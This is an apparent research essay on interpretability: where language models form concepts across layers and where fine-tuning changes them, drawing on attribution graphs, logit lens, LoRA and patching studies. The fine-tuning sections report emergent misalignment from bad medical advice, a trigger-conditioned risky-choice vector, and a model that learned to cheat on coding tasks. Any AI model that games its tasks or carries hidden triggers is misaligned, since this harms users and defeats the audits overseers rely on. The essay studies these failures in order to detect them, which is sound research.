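The graph also has a parallel path, in which the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general, including football, while the Jordan path promotes basketball and lowers football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on those at the start of the other. Enrichment and extraction therefore describe only the Jordan path, and the other path begins to promote a type of answer without using information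 about who the subject is.

### Which language the middle layers use

If the middle layers hold concepts and the late layers turn them into words, translating a prompt should mainly change activity in the early and late layers. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the central, multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned attribution graphs.

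Swapping features gave stronger evidence that the three languages share a mechanism. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features in each language with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in that language. Replacing the features for "small" with ones for "hot" likewise produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. However, the synonym swap only began to work at about four times the normal activation in all three languages. For whole paragraphs and their translations, features in the middle layers overlapped much more between languages than those near the first or last layer.

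Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the shared format is closer to English. They applied the logit lens to four open models while the models wrote sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B was writing about a boat on "l'eau" and "lac", the lens showed "water" and "lake" first. In Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent appeared in the intermediate readings for 41% of the words generated by Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages, and 71% of those generated by Gemma-2-27B. In Aya and Llama, nouns and verbs often went through English, but words such as prepositions and articles seldom did.

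A lens can't settle this dispute by itself, because it would decode even a language-neutral vector as English if an English word were the closest match. Lindsey and colleagues found that multilingual features in Haiku do connect more strongly to English output words, while other languages rely more on additional language-specific features. They conclude that the concepts are shared and that English is the default output.

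In steering experiments, which don't depend on a lens, Schut and colleagues pushed the models toward topics such as animals while the models wrote in languages other than English. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. This could mean that the concepts aren't completely language-neutral, but it is also compatible with mostly shared concepts, because a model that has seen far more English may just give a cleaner estimate of "animal" from English sentences.

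*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the default language depends on the model. The researchers applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a Chinese-developed model that accepts speech and other sounds, while it processed English questions about audio clips. At the audio positions, 52.6% of the real words that the lens ranked first were English and 38.5% were Chinese. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first on 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so these readings weren't just frequent words.

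On either account, a concept precedes its wording. But in Haiku, features that track the language of the prompt are active at the last position in the first few layers, and replacing them changes the output language. The model therefore has the information about which language to use from the start, in parallel with the concept, and applies it in the late layers.

### Early answers and late conversion

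With longer chains of facts, the answer can become decodable before the steps that should lead to it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded the entities in questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer was decodable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity was at the subject. If the model solved the steps strictly in order, each intermediate entity should become decodable before the entities that depend on it. Such inversions became more common as the number of steps increased.

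This means that one can't infer a circuit by sorting concepts by the layer where they first appear. It doesn't refute the Texas circuit, where interventions showed that the intermediate step matters. An answer could become decodable early as a guess based on associations, like the direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and the slower path could confirm it later. The model might also represent the intermediate entity earlier, in a form that the decoder doesn't detect.

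Language models tend to convert their internal representations into output words late. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether the logit lens's top five words included the current word or the next one. In the first few layers, the lens mostly returned the current word. In the middle layers, it often returned meaningless fragments of computer code. It shifted to the next word around layer 17 of 26, and Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B showed similar shifts at different depths.

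Billa's nonlinear probe recovered most answers from this model's middle layers, where the logit lens recovered none, so the late shift probably marks when the model converts information into the format of the output vocabulary rather than when it computes that information. The depth also varies between words in the same sentence, so no single layer separates concepts from answers for every token. In one passage containing "chord into the intensities of its", "into" was readable at the preceding word, "chord", from layer 18, while "its" was readable at "of" only from layer 21.

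Not every layer adds a new step. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), cited by Lys and colleagues, found that early layers change the residual stream a lot and later ones mostly refine it. Ameisen and colleagues graphed how a model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using transcoders that each write to only one layer. They found a path of seven features in a row that all represented Copenhagen. Repetition like this may strengthen a signal, but it isn't further reasoning. A small refinement can still decide the answer if two candidate words have nearly equal scores.

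### Deleted layers and self-repair

Fan and colleagues deleted each of Qwen3-Omni's 48 layers in turn by passing the layer's input on unchanged, and measured accuracy on 40 audio clips. Deleting the first layer, where the sound enters the language model, lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points. Deleting any one interior layer lowered it by no more than 10 points, and the average change in each part of the network, excluding the first layer, was within one point of zero. This suggests that no single middle layer holds the decisive concept, since deleting such a layer should ruin the answer.

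Fan and colleagues also tested which ability failed when they deleted a layer, using a clip about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Deleting either of the first two layers prevented the concept of an assassination from forming, and deleting the last prevented a valid answer. No single deletion removed the recalled answer from the intermediate readings. They conclude that only the two ends of the network are irreplaceable. The evidence for this is much stronger for the first layer than for the last. The conclusion about the last layer rests on this one clip, and it gets little support from the average results, because deletions in the final part of the network did little harm on average.

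Patching in the same model showed an order that deletion had not shown. The researchers took ten clips that the model answered correctly with sound and wrongly with the sound blanked out, then copied states from the original run into the blanked run. At the audio positions, copying early layers restored all ten correct answers, copying middle layers restored nine, and copying only the last fifth restored none. At the text positions, copying the middle layers also restored nine. So by the middle of the network, the needed information was available at both the audio and text positions, and by the last fifth the audio positions no longer mattered.

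When deleting a layer has little effect, the layer may have contributed little, or other components may have made up for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case of 70% compensation. At that rate, if an attention head adds 2 to the logit difference, disabling it leads later heads to add 1.4 more, and the logit difference falls by only 0.6.

Some self-repair requires no backup component, because the model rescales the final vector. Suppose this vector is (3, 4), a larger first number makes the answer "True" more likely, and the model rescales every vector to length 1. The first number becomes 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a component that supplied 1 of the 3 leaves (2, 4), which has a length of about 4.47, so the first number becomes about 0.45. Dividing by the old length of 5 would have given 0.4, so rescaling makes up about a quarter of the loss.

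Late layers may also compensate for a deletion by suppressing an answer less. Lindsey and colleagues often found features that become active just before a particular word and lower that word's score, including one for "Austin". If a deletion weakens the signal for "Austin", this feature should weaken too, and part of the lost score would return. Distinguishing self-repair from irrelevance of the deleted layer requires measuring later components' outputs before and after the deletion. Fan and colleagues didn't do this, so their experiment shows that single interior layers are dispensable but not why.

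### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Part of the problem is that the replacement model doesn't fully match the original. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model with transcoder features. Without error terms, the resulting model's top word matched the original's on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Adding error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms or trace where they come from. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input words and the rest to error terms.

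A replacement model that gives the right outputs may still compute them differently from the original model. One layer after a small perturbation, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each later layer.

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a circuit look shallower than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy network with a known two-step mechanism. The network computes "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true" by checking the two halves in its first layer and combining them in its second. According to the LessWrong account of this work, the trained transcoder reproduced every output perfectly but used no second-layer features. It had learned to go straight from the inputs to the result, because a feature that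 is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty during training.

Because the method tends to skip steps, the "Texas" step is unlikely to be an artefact, though the direct connections from Dallas to Austin could partly be. The same bias makes cross-layer graphs a poor guide to where in the network a step happens. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in these graphs came from the first two layers, while single-layer transcoders gave contributions spread fairly evenly across the network.

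Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, using neurons that promote years after the starting date. The transcoder also produced features that promote later years. But unlike those neurons, one of the most influential features responded in much the same way whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The method seems able to find relevant parts while giving them different roles from those in the known circuit.

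Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, only what information moved between positions. When Haiku was asked in what year World War II ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph showed that it had copied the letter from the correct option. The graph didn't show how Haiku identified that option as correct, because that step worked by directing attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits avoid transcoder error, but their method still freezes attention when assigning influence.

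### How far the division of labour holds

Across many prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found input features near the start of their graphs, more abstract features in the middle and features for specific output words near the end. Earlier token positions had influential features mostly in earlier layers, while the last position had them at every depth. Much of the path from concept to answer therefore runs through the last position, after attention has moved the relevant information there.

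The Llama neurons show the order more precisely because each belongs to a single layer. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The "Dallas" neurons were in layers 0 and 5, and the "say Austin" neurons were in layers 30 and 31. In between, "Texas" had neurons in layers 6 and 21, and "say a capital" had neurons from layer 17 to layer 23. These two groups overlapped, so a neuron in layer 21 could belong to either the concept or the readout.

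Along many individual paths, earlier layers generally write the concept and later layers convert it into an answer. This order doesn't set a single boundary for the whole network, because paths of different lengths run in parallel and the readout can begin before the concept is complete. If fine-tuning changes layer 21, we can't tell from the layer's number alone whether it changed what the model represents or how it answers.

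## Where fine-tuning changes a network

The most direct way to find out where fine-tuning changed a model is to subtract the old weights from the new ones, layer by layer. Researchers also compare the two models' internal vectors or features, train only some of the layers, and swap blocks of layers between the models. These methods often identify different parts of the network. Weights and vectors tend to change most near the output, while adapters (the small additions that LoRA trains) often work best in the middle. These findings are compatible because a layer can change a lot without mattering to the new behaviour, and a small change in a middle layer can have large effects in later layers.

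### How far weights and vectors move

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied Mistral 7B and the open OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these models because the developers had released versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no later training stage. To measure weight change, they fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and computed how much each layer's attention matrices changed overall. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal is strongest next to the output and weakens as it travels back through the network.

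The size of the update also depends on the training method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from post-training with reinforcement learning, reports that full fine-tuning moved the weights about seven times as much as LoRA did. Full fine-tuning also changed the unembedding, which LoRA left untouched.

A behaviour may need much less change than full fine-tuning produces. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning changed its weight matrices in many directions. The stable rank of the change, a rough count of the directions that carry most of it, was between 40 and 100 in most layers. But LoRA of rank 1, which can change each matrix in only one direction, made the model about as safe and preserved its reasoning better.

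Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to compare the internal vectors of two models. It calculates how similar the vectors for each pair of inputs are within each model, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. A value of 1 means they match. In the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 64 layers, Zhao and colleagues found that CKA between the base and SFT versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, saw the same pattern in smaller models that they fine-tuned for single tasks. The lowest values, between 0.7 and 0.9, were in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

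A large difference near the output doesn't mean that fine-tuning did much there, because a layer also responds to differences that it receives from earlier layers. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separate the two effects by running the base model's version of a layer on the fine-tuned model's vector. Let h be the vector that enters the layer in the fine-tuned model, and g the corresponding vector in the base model. If the two versions of the layer add F_ft(h) and F_base(g), the difference between the models grows by

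F_ft(h) − F_base(g) = [F_base(h) − F_base(g)] + [F_ft(h) − F_base(h)].

The first bracket is the original layer's response to a changed input. The second, which Nuti and colleagues call the fine-tuning component, is the effect of the layer's new weights. CKA does not separate these two effects.

Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 10 of a 20-layer network, shifting the vector by 1 unit, and each later layer increases the shift by a tenth. After layer 20 the shift is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 units. This is the largest shift anywhere in the network, although the last ten layers still have their original weights.

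### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li and colleagues compared the amount of change in each layer with its causal importance. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They then looked for the components that each fine-tuned model relied on, using edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. It compares an ordinary prompt with a corrupted one, for example "a sometimes tedious film" with "tedious" masked, and scores each connection between two components:

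score = | average of (gradient · change in activation) |.

The change in activation is how much the activation differs between the two prompts, and the gradient estimates how much this change would affect the logit difference between the right answer and the closest alternative.

Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and checked them with real patching. Replacing these connections' contributions with those from the corrupted prompt lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44% to 67%, so the selected connections matter more, but the test doesn't separate them sharply from the rest. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Many other layers contributed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the amount of change is only weakly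 related to causal importance.

I would expect this even if every change did something useful.

The attribution scores compare two prompts within the fine-tuned model, so they identify everything the model uses for the task, including components from pretraining that fine-tuning didn't change. If fine-tuning mostly uses existing components, the important ones needn't have changed much. Still, the result means that the amount of change is a poor guide to which components are important.

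Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the changes themselves. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the model worse at a different kind of task. When the researchers froze the components that were important to both tasks and trained only the rest, the model did between 2% and 84% better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, in all nine combinations they tried. Changes to the shared components therefore probably caused some of the decline, although freezing any part of a network limits what training can disrupt.

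### Training only some layers

Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal segments and put LoRA adapters in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters about the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with adapters in only one segment and 28% with adapters in every layer. The paper calls this segment "upper-middle", but in its notation the segment is the second of the five from the input.

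The best placement for the adapters varied with the size of the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adapters in the middle three fifths of the layers scored 30%, against 27% for adapters in all layers. In the largest model, adapters in the second and third fifths scored 32%, against 29% for all layers. Choosing the best of several placements after seeing the results exaggerates its lead over a single full-depth run. The poor results at the two ends of the network are more consistent. Adapters in only the first fifth scored 22% in the 13-billion-parameter model, and adapters in only the last fifth scored 13.5% in the smallest model, where full-depth LoRA scored 19%. In a test on toxic text with the layers divided into ten segments, accuracy rose from 45% for the first segment to 48% for the fifth, then fell to 38% for the last.

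The same researchers also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models, but the effects were too small to show much about where fine-tuning changes the network. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 0.001, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003, or three questions in a thousand.

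Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained their 14-billion-parameter model, with the 48-layer Qwen2.5 architecture, to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests paired with refusals. They compared rank-1 adapters on one feed-forward matrix per layer in layers 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40, and measured safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on mathematics, science and programming problems. The middle placement gave the best combination of safety and reasoning. It matched adapters in all layers on mathematics and science and was slightly behind on programming, while the early and late placements were noticeably worse.

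The paper connects this to earlier evidence that middle layers represent harmfulness most clearly. That is plausible, but a placement can also score badly because it damages reasoning, even if it teaches refusal well. The "late" group also shares eight layers with the middle group and leaves out the last few layers, where weights and vectors usually change most.

Training every layer sometimes works better than training a selection. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) used a short causal test to choose which layers of a 36-layer model to train on Chinese instructions. Training 12 layers chosen this way gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 4.10 points, or 25%, lower than training 12 chosen at random, which implies a perplexity of about 12.3. Training all 36 layers lowered it to 5.75. By contrast, *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) chose layers by how much they contributed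 to changes in internal representations, and removed up to half the trainable parameters without losing performance. Representational change may therefore still help in deciding where to train, even if it doesn't identify the components that a task depends on.

These experiments all test where an adapter can produce a behaviour. Training that can change every layer may produce the same behaviour in different layers.

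### When a LoRA acts as a steering vector

For an input x, a LoRA adds B(Ax) to the output of the original matrix, where A and B are the two thin matrices. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds (a · x)b. The input determines only how much of the direction b it adds. At rank 64, the adapter could add a different mixture of 64 directions for every input.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that rank-64 adapters often make little use of this freedom. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on examples that imply something without stating it. In one task, the model learned to choose either consistently risky or consistently safe options in many scenarios, and could afterwards identify its own attitude to risk. An adapter in layer 22 alone worked as well on this task as adapters in all layers.

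The researchers then collected the vectors that each single-layer adapter added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 positions in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so they lay along nearly the same line. For the model trained to choose safely, the logit lens translated the average vector into words such as "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". On another task, adding an extracted vector in early layers without the adapter reproduced the behaviour, though less reliably.

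A single-layer adapter changes the weights in only one layer. The later layers keep their original weights, so they produce the new behaviour by processing a changed input. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept and has circuits that use it, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates them.

The later layers can make a constant vector act conditionally. In one task, the model had to choose the risky option only if the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers trained a single vector for this and added it at the last position whether or not the trigger was present. The model still made almost no errors on new examples of the same kind. When they restored the base model's attention queries (the vectors that determine what a position attends to) at that position in all layers, the trigger no longer affected the model's choice. The vector probably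 changes the queries so that the last position attends to the trigger, which has an effect only if the prompt contains one.

Retraining with different random seeds gave vectors with low similarity to one another, at least on the task where the researchers checked this. So even when one direction is enough to produce a behaviour, other directions may produce it too.

CKA can't detect a constant shift in the layer where the shift occurs. It subtracts the average vector before comparing the models, so adding the same vector to every input's activations leaves the score at exactly 1. The score falls only in later layers, if they respond to the shift differently for different inputs. A middle layer that looks stable by this measure could therefore be the one where fine-tuning installed the behaviour.

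Other fine-tunes are harder to reduce to one direction. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher subtracted the average internal state of a clean Qwen2.5-7B model from that of a version fine-tuned with LoRA to give harmful medical advice. Removing the resulting direction from the fine-tuned model raised its safe answers from 3 to 10 out of 36, while copying the clean model's outputs into 17 of its middle-layer attention heads raised them to 27. The parts that the adapter had modified most weren't the ones that changed the answers (rank correlation −0.17).

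Adding the direction to the clean model reduced its preference for the safe answer on multiple-choice questions from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but did not clearly lead it to write unsafe answers. When the model wrote its own answers to 15 questions, 9 were safe and 2 were unsafe, compared with 12 safe and 1 unsafe when a random direction of the same size was added. That difference could easily be chance.

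The failed intervention added one averaged direction to one layer at constant strength. A LoRA can vary the strength from token to token and act in several layers, and averaging discards that information. The failure doesn't rule out a compact cause, since the LoRA that installed the behaviour is itself a compact change.

### Emergent misalignment

Models trained on bad medical advice often also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general persona that gives bad advice, because this is easier than learning many separate medical errors.

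*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for such personas by comparing features before and after fine-tuning. After four models were trained on three harmful datasets, 17% to 35% of their answers were misaligned. Versions trained on harmless data rarely became misaligned. In each layer the researchers analysed, only 7% to 27% of the sparse autoencoder's features changed their activity under either kind of training, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change.

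In all four models, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. Early layers mostly had features for the structure of the prompt, and later layers had features for the structure of the output. This fits the idea that the training changes a concept in the middle of the network. But the categories depend on how researchers label the features, and a feature can become more active without causing the harmful answers.

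The altered states appear to affect the model's answers. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) let an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B write answers while attending to the stored states of a version trained on bad medical advice. The answers were misaligned 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the unmodified model on its own. For the misaligned models, much of the shift came from a few positions that were the same in every training example, especially the last token of the prompt.

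### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace even when the model reads text that has nothing to do with its training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five positions, the researchers computed the average difference in the middle layer:

δ(j) = average of [h_ft(j) − h_base(j)].

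They read this vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt designed to make the model name what the vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the same model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, adding the vector made it give advice about high-growth stocks instead.

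The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment. An AI agent that received these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a constant push toward finance helps on all of them. The push does affect the output, since removing it made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text.

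Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Broad post-training also uses varied data, so an auditor shouldn't expect it to leave such an obvious trace. The researchers chose the middle layer in advance because they expected it to have the richest representations, so the study doesn't show that middle layers change more than others.

The Jacobian lens has also revealed traces after longer training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined four checkpoints of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they made the answer begin with "I" and applied the lens to the middle layers at that word. "Fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent in the three checkpoints with some of the cheating-related training and essentially absent in the clean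 one. The words appeared once the model had trained on documents describing such cheats, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks strengthened the signal, and later safety training only partly reduced it. The lens showed no such signal on prompts that weren't about coding.

### The assistant's reactions while reading

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a production model with its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and says all the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", well before the assistant's turn, the post-trained model's middle layers gave "safe" and "safely" for the smaller dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger. The base model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both.

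In nine other prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Both models responded with sympathy, and words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both during those responses. In the post-trained model, these words also tended to rank high earlier, while it was processing the user's message. The researchers suggest that a post-trained model no longer needs to predict what the user will write, so it can use those positions to prepare the assistant's response.

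Post-training also added reactions to the model's own behaviour. When the researchers made the model choose an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the middle layers, although the model then argued for the imposed choice 88% of the time. When they told it not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model. The researchers acknowledge that the second result is harder to interpret, because the instruction itself might produce the word whether or not the model follows it.

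The Tylenol comparison is the best evidence here that fine-tuning changes how the model represents a concept. In the post-trained model, the same lens gives different readings for the two doses, so the vectors must differ in a way related to danger. The evidence from the base model is weaker, because that model might represent the danger in a form the lens misses. Training a probe for dangerous doses on both models at the same position would help settle whether it does.

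### Which measurements concern the concept

Weight differences and CKA can show that something changed, but not whether the model now represents a particular concept, such as truth or harm, differently. Training only some layers shows where a change is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but that change could affect the concept itself or how later layers use it.

Activation differences and features do have identifiable content, but this content may be the same for every input. If t and f are the average vectors for true and false statements and fine-tuning adds v to both, the difference between them is

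(t + v) − (f + v) = t − f.

The layer separates true from false exactly as before, even if v changes the answer that later layers produce. So v changes only what accompanies the concept of a statement's truth, although for a property of the model's own stance, such as recklessness, v could itself be the changed concept. Measuring a changed concept therefore requires comparing how the two models distinguish the same cases, at positions where the relevant information is available.

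In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Within each version, they patched states from true statements into false ones and mapped the layers and positions that changed the answer. After coarse rounding, the base model's maps correlated with those of the post-trained versions at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed similar after post-training, but the direction associated with refusal changed. Post-training can thus leave one concept largely in place while changing the representation of another. Even a concept that stays in place can lead to a different answer if later layers use it differently, and testing for this requires exchanging states between the base and post-trained models.

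## Does fine-tuning change the concept or the way it is read?

Under the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training should leave a model's concepts mostly unchanged. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023 and supported it by showing that a thousand examples were enough to make a base model good at following instructions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original claim that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, swapping the internal states that hold a concept between a base model and its post-trained version should not change either model's answers.

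Laubrock tried this exchange and found that it left the answers mostly unchanged from about the middle of the network onward. In the lower half, it sometimes changed them a lot, depending on the model and the judgment.

The study, from November 2026, covers six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The OLMo and Apertus developers also published checkpoints after each stage of post-training, so the effect of SFT can be separated from that of later stages. For each judgment, Laubrock compared how well a linear probe separates the two classes with how well the model's own answers separate them. The answer score is the log probability of one answer word minus that of the other, averaged over both orders of the options. He expressed both results as d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if the ordering is inverted.

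### Negated statements

The negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", come in 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement about a city. With this many pairs, d′ can't exceed 4.54, a value that means all or nearly all pairs are in the right order.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after SFT | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
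| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |

In every base model, a probe at the last prompt position, two thirds of the way through the layers, decoded the truth of the statements perfectly. Yet the OLMo 2 base model made little use of this information in its answers, and the Apertus base model tended to favour "True" more for false statements than for true ones, which gave it a negative d′. Both models answered "False" almost every time, but a constant bias can't make d′ negative. SFT corrected the answers of both models. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered well, and post-training made OLMo 3's answers somewhat worse.

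A second probe suggests that the faulty answers were based on whether the city and country belong together. Laubrock trained it on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. In the two base models, it scored false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. This is expected if the probe's direction encodes only whether the city and country belong together. Bokaro and China don't, so the probe scores the true statement that Bokaro is not in China as false. When he trained the same kind of probe on the SFT checkpoints, it ordered the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. He didn't test whether this direction predicts the answers to individual statements. OLMo 2's answers after SFT can't depend on it alone, because their d′ was 3.36, compared with the probe's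 0.69.

Post-training changed most models' answers much less on affirmative statements about varied facts. The OLMo 2 base model already scored 1.79 on these statements, against 2.15 for its probe, so its answers already reflected most of the information the probe detected.

The table doesn't establish that SFT changed only the readout. A probe that is already at its maximum before SFT can't show an improvement, and these probes read the last position, where the model forms its answer, rather than the statement itself. Testing whether the statement's representation changed requires swapping parts between the two checkpoints.

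### Where the repair appears

Laubrock first used stitching, which feeds the output of one checkpoint's lower layers into the upper layers of the other. On a subset of 300 pairs, the Apertus base model scored −0.87 and its SFT version scored 4.15, the highest score possible with 300 pairs. When the first 8 of the 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, the score stayed at 4.15. It fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16. In OLMo 2, the repair was also intact with 8 base layers and gone with 16. The weights that matter most for the repair are therefore in layers 9 to 16, well before the output.

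Stitching replaces the states at every position, so it can't separate the effect of the statement from that of the text after it. To separate them, Laubrock copied the residual stream from one checkpoint into the other only at chosen positions, after a single layer each time. In this prompt, the question comes before the statement, and the statement is followed only by an instruction to give a one-word answer and then the cue "Answer:".

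On the 100 pairs in this test, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.34 and its SFT version 3.09. When the base model received the SFT model's states at the statement's positions after layer 12, its score rose to 2.59. Those states therefore carried

(2.59 − 0.34) / (3.09 − 0.34) = 0.82

of the repair. The shares at nearby layers show the repair moving to later positions:

| OLMo 2, after layer | SFT states at the statement | SFT states after the statement |
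|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The two shares in each row needn't add up to 100%, because both places can hold the same information, or each can depend on the other. From layer 20 onward, the statement's states carried nothing, and the last position alone carried 89% or more.

When the SFT model's version of the statement was copied in at layer 12, all the layers above and all the other positions still belonged to the base model, so the base model's own readout could evidently turn that version into the right answer. In the reverse exchange, copying the base model's version into the SFT model at the same layer lowered the SFT model's score from 3.09 to 1.38. So in OLMo 2, SFT changed the concept representation as well. The base model already had the information, since the probe could decode it at the last position. I think SFT most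 likely changed the form in which the statement's positions hold it.

The Apertus results fit better with fine-tuning changing how the concept is read while leaving the concept itself unchanged. The SFT model's states at the statement's tokens never accounted for more than 23% of the repair, while its states at later tokens accounted for 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. Copying the base model's states at the statement's tokens into the SFT model didn't lower its score at any layer. This is weak evidence, though, because the SFT model's score was already at the maximum, so a small loss would not have shown.

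When the question comes before the statement, the task might affect how a model encodes the statement. Laubrock ruled this out for OLMo 2 by putting the statement first, so that its states couldn't depend on the question. The statement's states still carried 36%, 75% and 61% of the repair at layers 10, 12 and 14, so SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, whatever the task. In Apertus, the statement's states carried none of the repair when the statement came first.

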